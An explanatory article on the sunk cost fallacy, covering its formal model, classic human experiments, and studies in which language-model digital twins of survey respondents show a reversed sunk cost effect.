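# The sunk cost fallacy in language models: the reversed effect and its explanations

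## What the sunk cost effect is and how it is measured in people

A sunk cost is money, time or effort that has been spent and cannot be recovered. The price of a non-refundable ticket is sunk once the buyer has paid it, and so are the years a company has put into a product it has yet to sell. In standard economic theory, sunk costs should not affect a decision, because they are the same whichever option a person chooses. People nevertheless tend to continue with something because they have already invested in it. Psychologists and economists call this tendency the sunk cost effect, or the sunk cost fallacy when they want to stress that it is a mistake. An older name is the Concorde fallacy, after the supersonic airliner that the British and French governments kept funding after its commercial case had collapsed.

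Researchers have since asked language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, the classic sunk cost questions. When the models had to answer as particular survey respondents, the effect reversed, and past spending made the simulated people less willing to continue. This is odd, and an exact statement of the economist's rule and the two ways of breaking it helps show why.

### The rule and a model of its violation

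The rule is to continue only if the expected future benefit exceeds the expected future cost. Suppose a publisher has spent 40,000 dollars on a textbook and needs another 10,000 to finish it. If the publisher expects 12,000 in sales, it should finish the book, even though the project as a whole will lose 38,000. If it expects 9,000, it should stop. The 40,000 already spent affects neither decision. Ignoring sunk costs is therefore not the same as quitting readily, and following the rule quite often means finishing a project that nobody should have started.

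Kleinberg, Oren and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Model for Sunk Cost Bias*, describe departures from the rule with a single number, λ (lambda). Write S for the sum already spent and E for the expected payoff from going on, meaning future benefits minus future costs. The agent continues if

E > −λS.

With λ at zero, S drops out and only the rule remains. With λ above zero, the agent commits the fallacy by treating quitting as a loss of λS. It will accept some expected loss to avoid quitting, and the more it has spent, the more loss it will accept. Kleinberg and his co-authors restrict λ to zero and above, but they explain in a footnote that a negative value would make the agent act as if stopping would return part of its investment. They call this "the opposite of sunk cost bias". It is the reversed effect, in which past investment makes continuing less likely.

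An agent has spent 8 and is offered two projects, one with an expected loss of 0.5 from here on and one with an expected gain of 0.5.

| λ | Continues only if E exceeds | Expected loss of 0.5 | Expected gain of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.8 | continues (error) | continues |
| 0 | 0 | stops | continues |
| −0.1 | 0.8 | stops | stops (error) |

Either error leaves the agent 0.5 worse off. The agent in the middle row makes neither, and it would make the same choice if it had spent nothing. An experimenter who compared its choices with and without the 8 already spent would find a null effect, meaning no difference between the conditions. Rationality alone therefore can't explain a reversed effect. The economist's rule is to ignore past spending, and a respondent who becomes less willing to continue as past spending rises breaks that rule in the opposite direction from the sunk cost fallacy.

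In the table, the agents with λ at zero and at −0.1 both stop the losing project. A scenario about a plainly hopeless project can therefore show a positive effect, but it cannot distinguish a respondent who ignores sunk costs from one who reacts against them. If almost nobody continues in either condition, no reduction can be seen, which is known as a floor effect. A reversal can be detected only when a fair number of people would continue the project even without the sunk cost.

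Kleinberg and colleagues also use the model to calculate what the bias costs. In their example, a slot machine pays 10 dollars with probability 1/3. The first round costs 3 dollars and every later round costs 4, so the first is worth playing, with an expected payoff of 1/3, and the second is not, at −2/3. A player with λ = 1/3 who loses the first round has sunk 3 dollars and so feels quitting as a loss of 1. Since −2/3 is better than −1, the player goes again. A player who knows about the bias in advance can foresee this. The whole gamble then has an expected payoff of −1/9, so this player stays away and gives up a first round that an unbiased player would have taken. In longer projects, each loss adds to the sum that unaware players have sunk and makes them more reluctant to stop, and their expected losses can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

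### Thaler's ticket

The modern study of the effect began with a thought experiment in Thaler's *Toward a positive theory of consumer choice* (1980), in which someone drives for miles through a snowstorm to a basketball game because the ticket had cost 40 dollars. In an account published by Chicago Booth, Thaler says the idea came from his own experience. He and a friend had free tickets to a game in Buffalo but stayed at home because of a snowstorm, and the friend remarked that they would have gone if they had paid full price.

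Thaler's explanation rests on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses. In this theory, each further unit of loss hurts less than the one before. *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) explains how this produces the effect. Let L(x) be the pain of losing an amount x, c the hardship of the storm and p the price of the ticket, and suppose that the pleasure of the game equals L(c). Someone with a free ticket is then indifferent between going and staying home. Someone who paid p compares the pleasure of the game minus L(c + p) if they go with a loss of L(p) if they stay home. They prefer to go because pain grows more slowly as losses increase, which makes L(c + p) smaller than L(c) + L(p).

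For example, suppose pain is the square root of the loss, with c = 16 and p = 9. The game is then worth 4. Going yields 4 minus the square root of 25, which is −1, while staying yields −3. The storm adds less pain to an existing loss than it would cause by itself. This holds only if the ticket holder still counts the ticket as an open loss. Someone who has written it off starts again from zero and is indifferent again. In this derivation the effect can only be positive, so it does not readily explain a reversal.

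### Arkes and Blumer's vignettes

A vignette is a short written scenario followed by a question about what one would do. In Arkes and Blumer's best-known vignette, the reader is president of an airline company that has invested 10 million dollars in a plane that radar cannot detect. When the project is 90% complete, a rival begins selling a radar-proof plane that is faster and far more economical. Of 48 students asked whether they would spend the last 10% of the research funds to finish the plane, 41 (85.4%) said yes. Other students read a version in which the company had spent nothing so far and an employee proposed spending the last 1 million dollars of its research money on such a plane. Only 10 of 60 (16.7%) agreed. This is a between-subjects experiment, in which each respondent sees one version and the researcher compares the groups. The sunk cost effect here is the difference between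 the two percentages, about 69 percentage points.

The two groups were offered different bargains. For 1 million dollars, the first group would get a plane with 10 million already spent on it, while the second would get a plane that cost 1 million in all. Arkes and Blumer saw the problem and ran the second version again with 10 million in place of 1 million, and again 10 of 60 people said yes. But this change made the future cost ten times higher. The definition requires future costs and benefits to be equal, and neither control group faced both the same remaining cost and the same finished plane as the group with the sunk cost. Arkes and Blumer conceded that their more complex stories leave room for other explanations. The size of the gap makes it hard to believe that sunk cost played no part, but some of the 69 points may be due to the first group's better bargain.

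Arkes and Blumer considered two other tests purer. In the first, students had bought a 100-dollar ski trip to Michigan and a 50-dollar one to Wisconsin, expected to enjoy Wisconsin more, and then noticed that the trips fell on the same weekend. With no refund possible, 33 of 61 chose Michigan. But in a later experiment in the same article, respondents had won a free trip to either place and learned only what each was worth, and 44 of 86 still chose the more expensive one. Arkes and Blumer took the similar proportions as a failure to show that personal involvement matters. The similarity also weakens the first result, because it suggests that a higher price attracts people even when they have paid nothing, perhaps as a sign of quality.

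In the other test, the first 60 people to ask for a season ticket at Ohio University's theatre box office were randomly assigned to pay the full price of $15 or a discounted price of $13 or $8. Over the first five plays, the full-price buyers used 4.11 tickets on average, against 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups. The groups no longer differed reliably in the second half of the season. This is modest evidence, because each group had fewer than 20 people and the one-tailed tests only just reached the usual significance threshold, but unlike most of the literature it concerns real money and actual attendance.

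Arkes and Blumer thought the sunk cost effect occurs because people don't want to appear wasteful. In one of their scenarios, a person has cooked two identical TV dinners, one bought for 3 dollars and the other for 5, and can eat only one. Most of the 89 respondents had no preference, but 21 chose the 5-dollar dinner and only 2 chose the 3-dollar one. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* repeated three studies of waste that Arkes published in 1996 and reproduced the results of two.

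Learning about sunk costs did not seem to help people avoid the effect. Arkes and Blumer gave the ski-trip question to 61 students in an economics class whose textbook and lectures had covered sunk costs that semester. Twenty of them chose the 100-dollar trip, as did 22 of 61 psychology students who had never taken economics. The doubts about the ski trip as a measure weaken this evidence, but it is an early sign that people can learn the principle in class without applying it to their choices.

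### Staw's two-stage task

Barry Staw's 1976 experiment gave the field the term "escalation of commitment", which means putting more into a failing course of action after having chosen or funded it. Business students played an executive with 10 million dollars of extra research money to give to one of a company's two divisions. They then learned how the divisions had done over the following five years and split another 20 million dollars between them as they liked. Half the students learned that the division that got the first 10 million had recovered, and the other half learned that it had declined further. Staw also varied whether the student or someone else had made the first choice.

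*Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993), which used Staw's own case materials, reports his central figures. Among students responsible for the first choice, those who got bad news put 64.8% of the new money into their original division, and those who got good news put in 46.0%. This difference does not measure λ, because the earlier investment was 10 million for everyone, and only the outcome and the responsibility for it varied. The paper adds that the students never had enough information to work out which division promised the better return, so either choice was defensible. Staw's task can therefore show that people responsible for a failure tend to favour it, but it cannot show that they are wrong to do so.

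It is uncertain whether people do lean that way. Armstrong and his colleagues moved the task to advertising and product design, with 365 participants. In five of seven comparisons, people given bad news reinvested less than those given good news. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (*Economics and Business Review*, 2021) used a Polish translation of Staw's scenario, also with 365 people. Their participants gave more money to whichever product was doing well, regardless of who had first chosen it. The preregistered *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support for Staw. Martens and Orzen, in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action* (2021), rebuilt the design to the standards of experimental economics. They found that people did react differently to bad news when it came with a financial loss and they had made the investment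 themselves. The escalation effect may therefore exist under some conditions, but it is not a fixed benchmark to compare language models against.

### How firm the human effect is

*Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, 2020) provides the cleanest evidence. It says a person shows the effect if having sunk resources into an option makes them more likely to choose it, even though those resources don't change its value. Testing this required a choice with a right answer. Online workers counted letters in blocks of Latin text, and those who did well enough earned a lottery ticket with a 10% chance of winning $10. They were then unexpectedly offered the chance to swap it for a ticket with a 20% chance of winning the same amount. There was no reason to keep the first ticket, but 62 of 268 people (23%) did.

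Some of that could be attachment to something people already own, which economists call the endowment effect. A second group therefore received the worse ticket free, without having to count letters, and 14 of 197 (7%) kept it. In a third group, 25 people chose between the two tickets and none took the worse one, so confusion about the odds is an unlikely explanation. The endowment effect thus accounts for about a third of the 23%, and the effort for the remaining 16 points. Pride in a good performance does not fit the results, because people who scored higher on the counting task were somewhat less likely to keep their ticket.

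Ronayne and colleagues also studied who makes the mistake. The best-known predictor is cognitive reflection, the ability to override an intuitive but wrong answer. In a standard test question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and people have to work out the price of the ball. Most people first think of ten cents, but the answer is five. People who scored one standard deviation higher on cognitive reflection were 11 to 12 percentage points less likely to keep the bad ticket. Verbal reasoning, which the study used to measure accumulated knowledge, also predicted the behaviour. Skill at abstract pattern puzzles did not, once the researchers controlled for verbal reasoning.

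An incentivised task with a dominated option is a good way to measure the effect, but most studies use vignettes, which have low reliability. *On the Low Reliability of Sunk Cost Vignettes* (2025) reports two experiments in which a total of 395 people each answered a set of scenarios. If the scenarios measure the same tendency, a person who honours sunk costs in one should be more likely to do so in the others. Researchers usually measure this consistency with omega, which runs from 0 to 1, and the normal standard is 0.7 to 0.8. Omega was 0.57 for seven scenarios from Arkes and Blumer and mostly below 0.2 for a wider set of twelve. In the first experiment, cognitive reflection correlated only with answers to the ski trip scenario, and in the second only with answers to a scenario about a holiday and a lottery.

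The seven-item scale behind the first of these results included at least one question without a sunk cost, which weakens that result. The article prints this question as an example, and it is Arkes and Blumer's control version, in which the airline has not yet spent anything. However, the second experiment gave the same result with other scenarios. Ronayne and colleagues had earlier reached a more positive conclusion. They found a single factor behind the answers to 18 scenarios, and their eight-item scale correlated with keeping the bad ticket, though only at 0.26. They used six-point answers while the later study used yes or no, which may explain part of the difference.

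Low reliability of this kind makes it hard to rank individuals by how prone they are to the fallacy. It matters less when comparing group averages, because a scenario can shift many people's choices without shifting the same people each time. But a result from one vignette may not carry over to the next, in people or in language models. People can also show the reversed effect, as *Sunk cost in investment decisions* (Negrini, Riedl and Wibral, 2022) found with real money at stake.

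### When past spending is a reason

Honouring a sunk cost can be reasonable. One reason is that past spending can carry information. Kleinberg and colleagues cite an argument by Preston McAfee and co-authors that, when nobody knows how long a project will take, the time already invested can hint at how much is left. Similarly, having waited a long time for a bus can make it more likely that one will arrive soon. A second reason is reputation. A manager known for abandoning projects may find it hard to recruit for the next one, and Armstrong and colleagues observe that persistence that is irrational for the firm may be rational for a manager whose career depends on avoiding a visible failure. A third is commitment, since someone who expects to lose motivation halfway through a worthwhile plan may do well to adopt a policy of finishing what they have paid for. In the model, all of these change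 E, the expected payoff from going on, and leave λ at zero. They can also favour quitting. If 9 million dollars have produced very little, that is evidence that the project is harder than it seemed, and a sensible person might quit sooner for having spent more. A vignette that leaves such inferences open can therefore produce a positive or a negative effect even in a reader who follows the economist's rule exactly.

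### Language models as respondents

Developers make a language model by training a neural network to predict the next piece of text across a vast body of writing. They then turn it into a useful assistant through post-training. This includes instruction tuning, in which the model learns from examples of requests with good responses, and reinforcement learning, which makes highly graded responses more likely. A researcher can then give the model a vignette as its prompt, the text to which it responds. Human respondents normally see only one version of a vignette, because seeing both would reveal what the study is testing. A researcher can give a model both versions, each in a fresh conversation, so that neither affects its response to the other.

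The researcher can ask for the model's own decision, or ask it to answer as somebody else. The persona prompt is the part of the prompt that specifies whom to answer as, and it may be as brief as an age and an occupation. A digital twin is a much fuller version: the model receives one real person's answers to a survey and must answer new questions as that person would. By the economist's rule, a model deciding for itself does well if past spending makes no difference, whereas a digital twin does well if it repeats its human's mistakes. For a twin of someone who honours sunk costs, even a null effect is therefore a failure. Researchers first reported the reversed effect in digital twins.

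## The reversed effect in simulated survey respondents

Companies already sell simulated respondents for market research, but until recently outsiders had little data to check them against, because no public survey included experiments. To fill this gap, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) released *Twin-2K-500*, a dataset on 2,058 Americans, along with a digital twin of each. Their survey included 16 classic experiments on biases in judgement and choice. In the sunk cost experiment, the twins showed the opposite effect to the humans.

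### The respondents and the coffee question

The team recruited through Prolific, an online survey panel, and aimed for a sample that matched the US population by age, sex and ethnicity. In late January 2025, 2,509 people completed the first wave. The 2,058 people in the final sample completed all four waves, spending an average of 2.4 hours in total. The fourth wave opened about four weeks after the first and repeated the bias experiments, with each person in the same condition as before. Comparing the two sets of answers shows how consistently people answer the same questions, which is a sensible standard for judging a twin.

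The sunk cost question comes from a 2008 article by Keith Stanovich and Richard West, which used video rental shops. Toubia and colleagues changed these to coffee shops. In the version without a sunk cost, Coffee Connection sells coffee for $1.50 a cup and is ten minutes away by car. Its competitor, Java Coffee, charges $2.00 and is half a block from the respondent's home. The respondent likes both coffees equally and has to say how many of the next 20 cups would come from Java Coffee.

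In the sunk cost version, the respondent has just paid $50 for a Coffee Connection discount card. The card halves the regular price of $3.00, so a cup again costs $1.50. Java Coffee then opens and charges $2.00. The distances and the final question stay the same.

In both versions, a ten-minute drive to Coffee Connection saves 50 cents a cup, or $10 over all 20. Whether that is worth the trouble depends on how a person values their time, so there is no single correct answer. But the $50 is gone whatever the card holder does next. Because the two groups also face the same prices and distances, they would give the same answer on average if everyone followed the economist's rule. In this respect the item is cleaner than Arkes and Blumer's radar-plane vignette, in which the two groups faced different bargains, although the item's two versions still differ in wording that could matter.

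The question is about cups bought from Java Coffee, the competitor, so a low number means loyalty to Coffee Connection, the shop that sold the card. In the first wave, people with the card expected to buy an average of 10.64 of their 20 cups from Java Coffee, and people without it expected to buy 14.88. The table shows the cups that would come from Coffee Connection, which is 20 minus each published average.

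| | With the card | Without the card | Sunk cost effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| First wave | 9.36 | 5.12 | +4.24 |
| Fourth wave | 8.99 | 5.54 | +3.45 |

This is the ordinary sunk cost effect, and it is large. In the first wave, people who had paid for the card planned almost twice as many trips to the distant shop as people who hadn't.

The two averages are easy to swap. In their summary of the experiments, Toubia and colleagues describe the prediction as more purchases in the sunk cost condition, which is true of Coffee Connection's cups but not of the Java Coffee cups that the question counts. Their appendix gives the full wording next to the results and makes clear that 10.64 is the average for people with the card. Confusion about which shop's cups were being counted could also make a normal effect look reversed in the twins.

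### How a survey record becomes a twin

Toubia and colleagues simulated each person by giving the same model a different prompt, rather than training a separate model for each. For each person, they combined the survey files and the person's answers into a record of every question the person had seen, the available options and the answer. They then split the record into three parts. The persona, the only part the model received, held everything from the first three waves except the bias experiments and a study of product prices. The second part held the person's first answers to those excluded questions, for scoring the twin. The third held the person's fourth-wave answers to the same questions, for measuring how consistently people answered them.

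The persona covered 14 demographic questions, 279 on personality, 85 on cognitive ability and 34 on economic preferences. Some of these measures, such as the tests of cognitive reflection and financial literacy and the scale from tightwad to spendthrift, could plausibly help to predict who honours sunk costs.

The team converted the persona to plain text and described any pictures in words. In the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the question, they told the model to answer as the person in the profile and to stay consistent with that person's earlier answers. The model then received the new question. For the main results, the team used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, with its temperature set to zero. Temperature controls the randomness of a model's output, and at zero the model gives more or less its most probable answer. Finally, the team converted the output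 back into the survey's coding and compared it with the human answer.

For numerical questions, the team defined accuracy as 1 minus the difference between the two answers as a fraction of the range of possible answers. If a person says 10 cups and the twin says 15, on a scale from 0 to 20, the accuracy is 75%. Across the 16 experiments and the price study, the twins averaged 71.72%. People predicted their own later answers with 81.72% accuracy, and random guessing scored 59.17%. The twins reached about 88% of the human benchmark but covered only a little over half the distance between random guessing and that benchmark.

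Such a high score is also possible when the effect is reversed. Suppose everyone with the card says 8 cups from Java Coffee and everyone without it says 12, while the twins say 12 with the card and 8 without. Each twin is off by 4 cups out of 20, so accuracy is 80% even though the effect is exactly reversed. The team had to compare the two groups' averages to find the reversal.

They also tried about a dozen variations, including a different text format, a short summary of the persona, instructions to reason before answering, a larger model and extra training on 500 of the respondents. Accuracy stayed between 67.88% and 71.92%. The bias experiment results, including the reversal, come from the plain-text version with GPT-4.1-mini.

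### A reversal among null effects

Ten of the eleven between-subjects experiments gave the expected result in the human sample both times. The twins fully reproduced six of the ten. In most of the failures, they gave much the same answer in every condition. For example, people judged a doctor's decision to operate more favourably when the patient survived, but the twins approved of it either way. In the Allais problem, each person faced one of two choices between gambles, and the majority preferences in the two groups contradicted each other. Every twin picked the safer gamble, whichever choice it faced. Another experiment gave people a high or low number before they estimated how many African countries belong to the United Nations. The number influenced people's estimates, but 98.8% of the twins gave the right answer, 54.

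These null effects could arise because the language model is better informed or more consistent than the people it imitates. In the coffee question, however, twins with the $50 card gave more of their purchases to Java Coffee than twins without it, so the past payment did influence the answers. A language model too rational to be affected by the $50 would also have failed to reproduce the human result, but it would have given the same number of cups in both conditions. In the formal model from the previous section, the twins behave as if λ were negative.

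The reversal remains when people and twins are scored in the same way, so it is real and not the result of the mix-up over which shop's cups were counted. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, recalculated the effect from the released predictions with identical scoring for both groups. They reported d, the difference between the two conditions divided by the standard deviation within them. For people, d was −0.620, meaning fewer cups from the competitor among those with the card. For twins, it was +0.908. The twins' effect also had the wrong sign in three of the other eleven contrasts, but it was much smaller (−0.243, −0.040 and −0.017).

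The result also rules out a floor effect. Twins without the card must have chosen Coffee Connection some of the time, because twins with the card chose it less often.

Toubia and colleagues suggested that some of the mismatches arise because twins fail to copy people's less rational behaviour or cannot set aside facts they know. They did not apply this explanation to the sunk cost result, which they left to future research. The twins did, however, reproduce a well-known inconsistency in which people are more willing to drive to another shop for a discount when it is a larger share of the price, even if the amount saved is the same. Wang and colleagues found a larger standardised effect in the twins (2.223) than in people (0.967). Like the coffee question, this problem weighs a drive against a small saving, so the model could evidently imitate, and even exaggerate, human inconsistency in a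 similar problem.

The mistake would matter to anyone who used the twins in place of a survey. For example, a coffee chain that tested a paid discount card on them would conclude that selling the card drives customers to a competitor, although the human answers suggest the opposite.

### The same question with six other models

A reversal in one small model could be peculiar to that model. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, repeated the exercise with six others: three versions of DeepSeek (V3-0324, V3.1 and V4-Flash), Qwen 2.5 Max, Gemma-4-31B-it and gpt-oss-120b. They used the same respondents and plain-text personas, and instructed each model to answer strictly from the persona. Each model answered every question once and was not asked to reason step by step. Unlike the original team, they generally left temperature and similar settings at the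 providers' defaults.

The effect reversed in every model except DeepSeek V4-Flash, five of the six. Including GPT-4.1-mini, it reversed in six of seven models, from four developers, so the reversal is not specific to one company's training or to a temperature of zero.

These six results are not independent, though, because all the models answered the same coffee question with the same 2,058 personas and similar instructions. If something in the wording pushes models towards Java Coffee when the card is present, it would push all of them. The repetition shows that the result holds across models, but it may not hold for other sunk cost problems. Sunk cost vignettes have low reliability in human studies, which is a reason for caution about generalizing from one question.

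The exception, DeepSeek V4-Flash, did not reverse the effect, although it received the same personas and question as the two older DeepSeek models, which both did. The wording therefore cannot produce a reversal by itself and must combine with something that varies between models. V4-Flash was also the best imitator overall, as the next table shows.

| Model | Human effects reproduced, out of 16 | Sunk cost effect reversed |
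|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 11 | no |
| DeepSeek V3-0324 | 7 | yes |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 7 | yes |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | 6 | yes |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6 | yes |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 5 | yes |

Average accuracy on individual answers would not have revealed this difference, since it ranged only from 67.8% to 72.0% across the six models. The two older DeepSeek models scored highest, so someone choosing a model by accuracy would have picked one that got the sunk cost effect backwards. V4-Flash also scored below gpt-oss-120b, although it reproduced almost twice as many human effects.

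Zhang and Ma compare the twins to *Homo economicus*, the perfectly rational agent of economic theory, and suggest that post-training, the models' preference for probable text or the framing of the tasks may be responsible. The comparison fits several of their results. In a task where the best strategy is to pick the more likely outcome every time, all the models did so, compared with 30% of people. But the comparison does not fit the sunk cost result, because *Homo economicus* would ignore the card.

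### When a tiny difference is statistically significant

Simulated answers tend to vary less than human ones. Zhang and Ma found this in their twins. In every task, the twins' answers also tended to be too high for people who gave low answers and too low for people who gave high ones. This happens when answers cluster in the middle. If every twin's answer were 12 cups, it would be 8 too high for a person who said 4 and 8 too low for a person who said 20.

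Low variation makes the usual test of significance misleading. The test divides the difference between two groups by the standard error, which measures how much that difference would fluctuate by chance. For two groups of n answers, each with standard deviation s, the statistic is

t = difference / (s × √(2/n)).

With 2,058 respondents split evenly, n is 1,029 and √(2/n) is about 0.044. Suppose the two groups differ by 0.2 cups out of 20, which is too small to matter in practice.

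| Standard deviation of the answers | t for a difference of 0.2 cups |
|---|---|
| 1 cup | about 4.5 |
| 6 cups | about 0.8 |

Researchers conventionally treat a t above about 2 as significant, so the same trivial difference is highly significant if the answers cluster tightly and undetectable if they are spread out. A standard deviation of six cups is realistic for people, since the first-wave difference of 4.24 cups and its t of 16.20 imply one of about 5.9.

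Standardised effect sizes have the same weakness, because they also divide by the variation within groups. The twins' d of 0.908 is larger than the human d of 0.620, but it would amount to only 0.9 cups if the twins' standard deviation were 1 cup, and to more than 5 cups if it were 6. The human d corresponds to 3.45 cups in the fourth wave. A reversal can thus be larger than the human effect in standardised units and much smaller in cups. When a question has a natural unit, the difference in that unit is the better guide to size, reported with the standard deviations.

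A further problem is that the test treats the 2,058 twins' answers as independent. All the answers in a set of twins come from one model, and if that model reads the card in an odd way, it may do so in all 1,029 prompts that mention it. Adding twins gives a more exact estimate of how that model responds to that wording, but little evidence about people, other models or other sunk cost problems. The appearance of the reversed effect in several models is therefore stronger support for it than a very high t-value, and testing a different sunk cost scenario would add more evidence than another thousand twins.

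### Why correcting the twins saves almost no human data

If the twins are wrong in a predictable way, a researcher might be able to correct them by surveying some real people, measuring the average error and adjusting the rest of the simulated answers. Wang and colleagues used a statistical method for this, called prediction-powered inference, to work out how many human respondents the twins could replace without making the final estimate less precise.

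Take the simplest case, the average answer to one question. The researcher has n people who have answered it, along with predictions from their twins, and N further twins whose humans have not answered. Let Y be a human answer, P a twin's prediction and w the weight that the researcher gives to the predictions. The estimate is

w × (average P among the N twins) + average of (Y − wP) among the n people.

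The first part of the estimate uses the twins' predictions, and the second part corrects them with real answers. If the predictions are 3 cups too high on average, the second part subtracts 3 cups on average. The estimate is therefore right on average even if the twins are badly biased.

How precise it is depends on something else, the correlation ρ (rho) between human answers and predictions. The variance of the correction term Y − wP is

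Var(Y) + w² Var(P) − 2wρ × SD(Y) × SD(P).

Only the last term can reduce the variance. If ρ is zero, that term disappears and any use of the twins adds noise, so the best weight is zero and the researcher is left with the average of the n human answers. The correction still removes the bias, but all the precision comes from the human answers. With a very large supply of twins and the best weight, the variance falls by at most a fraction ρ², so a correlation of 0.5 could reduce it by 25% and a correlation of 0.1 by only 1%.

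Two invented cases show why the correlation matters more than the average. If every twin answered exactly 3 cups too high, a researcher who knew the size of the error could recover every human answer, so the twins could replace a lot of human data. If the twins instead gave exactly the right set of answers, but shuffled at random among the respondents, their average would be correct. But their answers wouldn't help predict what any particular person would say, so they couldn't replace any human data.

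For an experiment, Wang and colleagues first subtract each condition's average from the answers. Otherwise a shared response to the card could pass for knowledge about individuals. The correlation that remains shows whether a twin can tell who will give an unusually high or low answer for their condition. These are some of the results for the GPT-4.1-mini twins:

| Experiment | Remaining correlation | Largest possible cut in variance | Effect in twins (d) | Effect in people (d) |
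|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | 0.000 | 0.0% | +0.908 | −0.620 |
| Framing | 0.003 | 0.0% | +0.941 | +0.761 |
| Myside bias | 0.170 | 2.9% | +0.175 | +0.344 |
| Proportion dominance | 0.260 | 6.7% | −0.040 | +0.224 |

On the sunk cost question, the correlation was zero to three decimal places. The twins got the direction of the average effect wrong and, separately, gave no useful information about individuals. In the framing experiment, which describes the same outcomes as lives saved or lives lost, the twins came close to the human effect but still did not predict how individual respondents differed. In the test of proportion dominance, which describes a benefit as either 98% or 500 lives, they got the direction wrong but had the highest correlation of all. A reversed effect alone would not have made the sunk cost twins useless for predicting individuals, because researchers could have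 corrected for it.

In practice, the savings are harder to achieve than these ceilings suggest, because researchers have to estimate the correlation from a limited number of human answers. Wang and colleagues simulated studies that had collected 90% of the answers they needed and tried to make up the rest with twins. This requires a correlation of about 0.32, since its square has to exceed the missing 10%. At the full sample size, none of the twelve experiments came close enough to that correlation for the method to work even once in 500 attempts. In a smaller design, with 114 of 128 planned answers collected, the estimated correlation was sometimes high enough by chance. The method then succeeded in 17.8% of attempts for proportion dominance and in none for sunk cost.

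Newer models might do better, but the gains were modest in a second study, about what American Democrats and Republicans think of each other. The researchers gave the models each respondent's party, which ought to be highly relevant. The average correlation rose from 0.190 with GPT-4.1-mini to 0.222 with GPT-5.4. Longer descriptions of the respondents helped some models and hurt others.

The question itself may partly explain the zero. If a person's answers to different sunk cost scenarios barely agree with each other, a profile built from other survey answers may do little to predict their answer to this one. Human answers are also noisy, which limits how well any method can predict them. Still, cognitive reflection predicted who kept the worse lottery ticket in the experiment by Ronayne and colleagues, and the personas included a cognitive reflection test. The model may therefore have had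 useful information that it did not use, or used wrongly.

The twins' answers must have varied within each condition, because a correlation could be calculated. This was not possible for the Allais problem, where the answers were identical. The profiles or some remaining randomness changed the number of cups, but these changes did not follow the real respondents' answers. The card did shift the average strongly. Because respondents were assigned the card at random, differences between their profiles are unlikely to explain that shift. It more probably comes from how the model handles a past payment when it answers for someone else, and perhaps also when it answers for itself.

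## What models do when they decide for themselves

To find out whether the reversal depends on imitation, researchers can leave out the survey profile and ask a model for its own decision. Their prompts often still give the model a job, such as airline president, but the model has no real person's answers to match. Most of these experiments found no sunk cost effect. Some found that models persist with a failing course, as people do, and one found a small reversal. In many of the vignettes, the models rarely continued with or without a sunk cost, which makes the null results less informative.

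### Why many vignettes cannot show a reversal

In a yes-or-no vignette, the sunk cost effect is the share of respondents who continue after a past investment minus the share who continue without one. If that second share, the baseline, is b, the effect can range from −b to 1 − b. A reversal can therefore be no larger than b, and it is impossible when b is zero. In Arkes and Blumer's radar-plane vignette, b was 16.7% among human respondents, so a reversal could have reached only about 17 percentage points, while the ordinary effect could have reached about 83.

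Small samples make this worse. Suppose a researcher collects 30 answers in each condition, and nobody in the sunk cost condition continues. Fisher's exact test, a significance test for small counts, gives p = 0.052 if 5 of the 30 in the other condition continue, just missing the usual 5% threshold, and p = 0.024 if 6 do. So at least a fifth of respondents must continue without a sunk cost before an experiment of this size can detect even a drop to zero. With 160 answers per condition, it is still enough for 6 respondents to continue, but they are only about 4% of the total in that condition.

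### ChatGPT in the manager's chair

In *A Manager and an AI Walk into a Bar*, Chen, Kirshner and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for 18 biases, using the versions OpenAI offered in June 2023. For sunk cost, they used the radar plane and two new vignettes. In one, a retailer has finished 90% of a run of dresses when a competitor starts selling an almost identical dress for just above what the retailer pays to make one. In the other, a company is building a warehouse near a planned transport route when it learns that the route will be cancelled. Each vignette also had a control version, in which an employee or manager suggests spending the last of the budget on such a project. The researchers gave each model every version 30 times, in separate requests.

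Both models mostly advised against spending the money in both versions of all three vignettes. Only GPT-3.5 showed any sign of the ordinary effect, and only in the warehouse vignette. It recommended completing the warehouse in 24% of cases when construction was under way and in none when a manager had suggested it. Chen and colleagues call this result borderline (p = 0.0105). They made six such comparisons, one for each model and vignette, and the chance of at least one looking this strong by luck alone is about 6%.

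Among Arkes and Blumer's students, 85% finished the plane, so the models clearly did not show the human tendency here. *AI Thinks Like Us*, a summary from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, lists the sunk cost fallacy among the human errors that ChatGPT does not make. That is fair, but a model that was less likely to continue because of past spending could have given much the same answers. If GPT-4 had approved the new plane as often as Arkes and Blumer's control group did, it would have done so 5 times in 30. Even a drop from 5 to zero would not have been statistically significant.

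GPT-4 did not follow textbook economics throughout the battery, either. One test concerned a ticket with a 2.08% chance of winning $70, making the ticket worth about $1.46 on average. GPT-4 always advised against selling the ticket for $2 when the prompt described it as already owned, but almost always advised against buying it at the same price. This is the endowment effect, which Ronayne and colleagues had to separate from the sunk cost effect in people. A general habit of weighing only future costs and benefits therefore does not explain GPT-4's answers about the plane. The projects' poor prospects may explain them.

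### What the larger batteries add

Other early tests covered many biases at once and provide less evidence about sunk cost than their size suggests. An appendix to *Heuristics and Biases in AI Decision-Making* (2024) prints answers from Meta's Llama 3.1 to a question about gambling. The model had to choose between staying at a table where it had already lost money and switching to another. In one answer it stayed, because it had "already invested $500 in chips" and leaving would mean giving up its potential winnings. In another it chose the second option on the basis of expected values, although it had calculated the same value, $100, for both. The first answer commits the sunk cost fallacy, which shows that a model can produce that reasoning. But two answers to one version of a question aren't enough to measure an effect, which also requires answers to a version in which nobody has lost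 anything.

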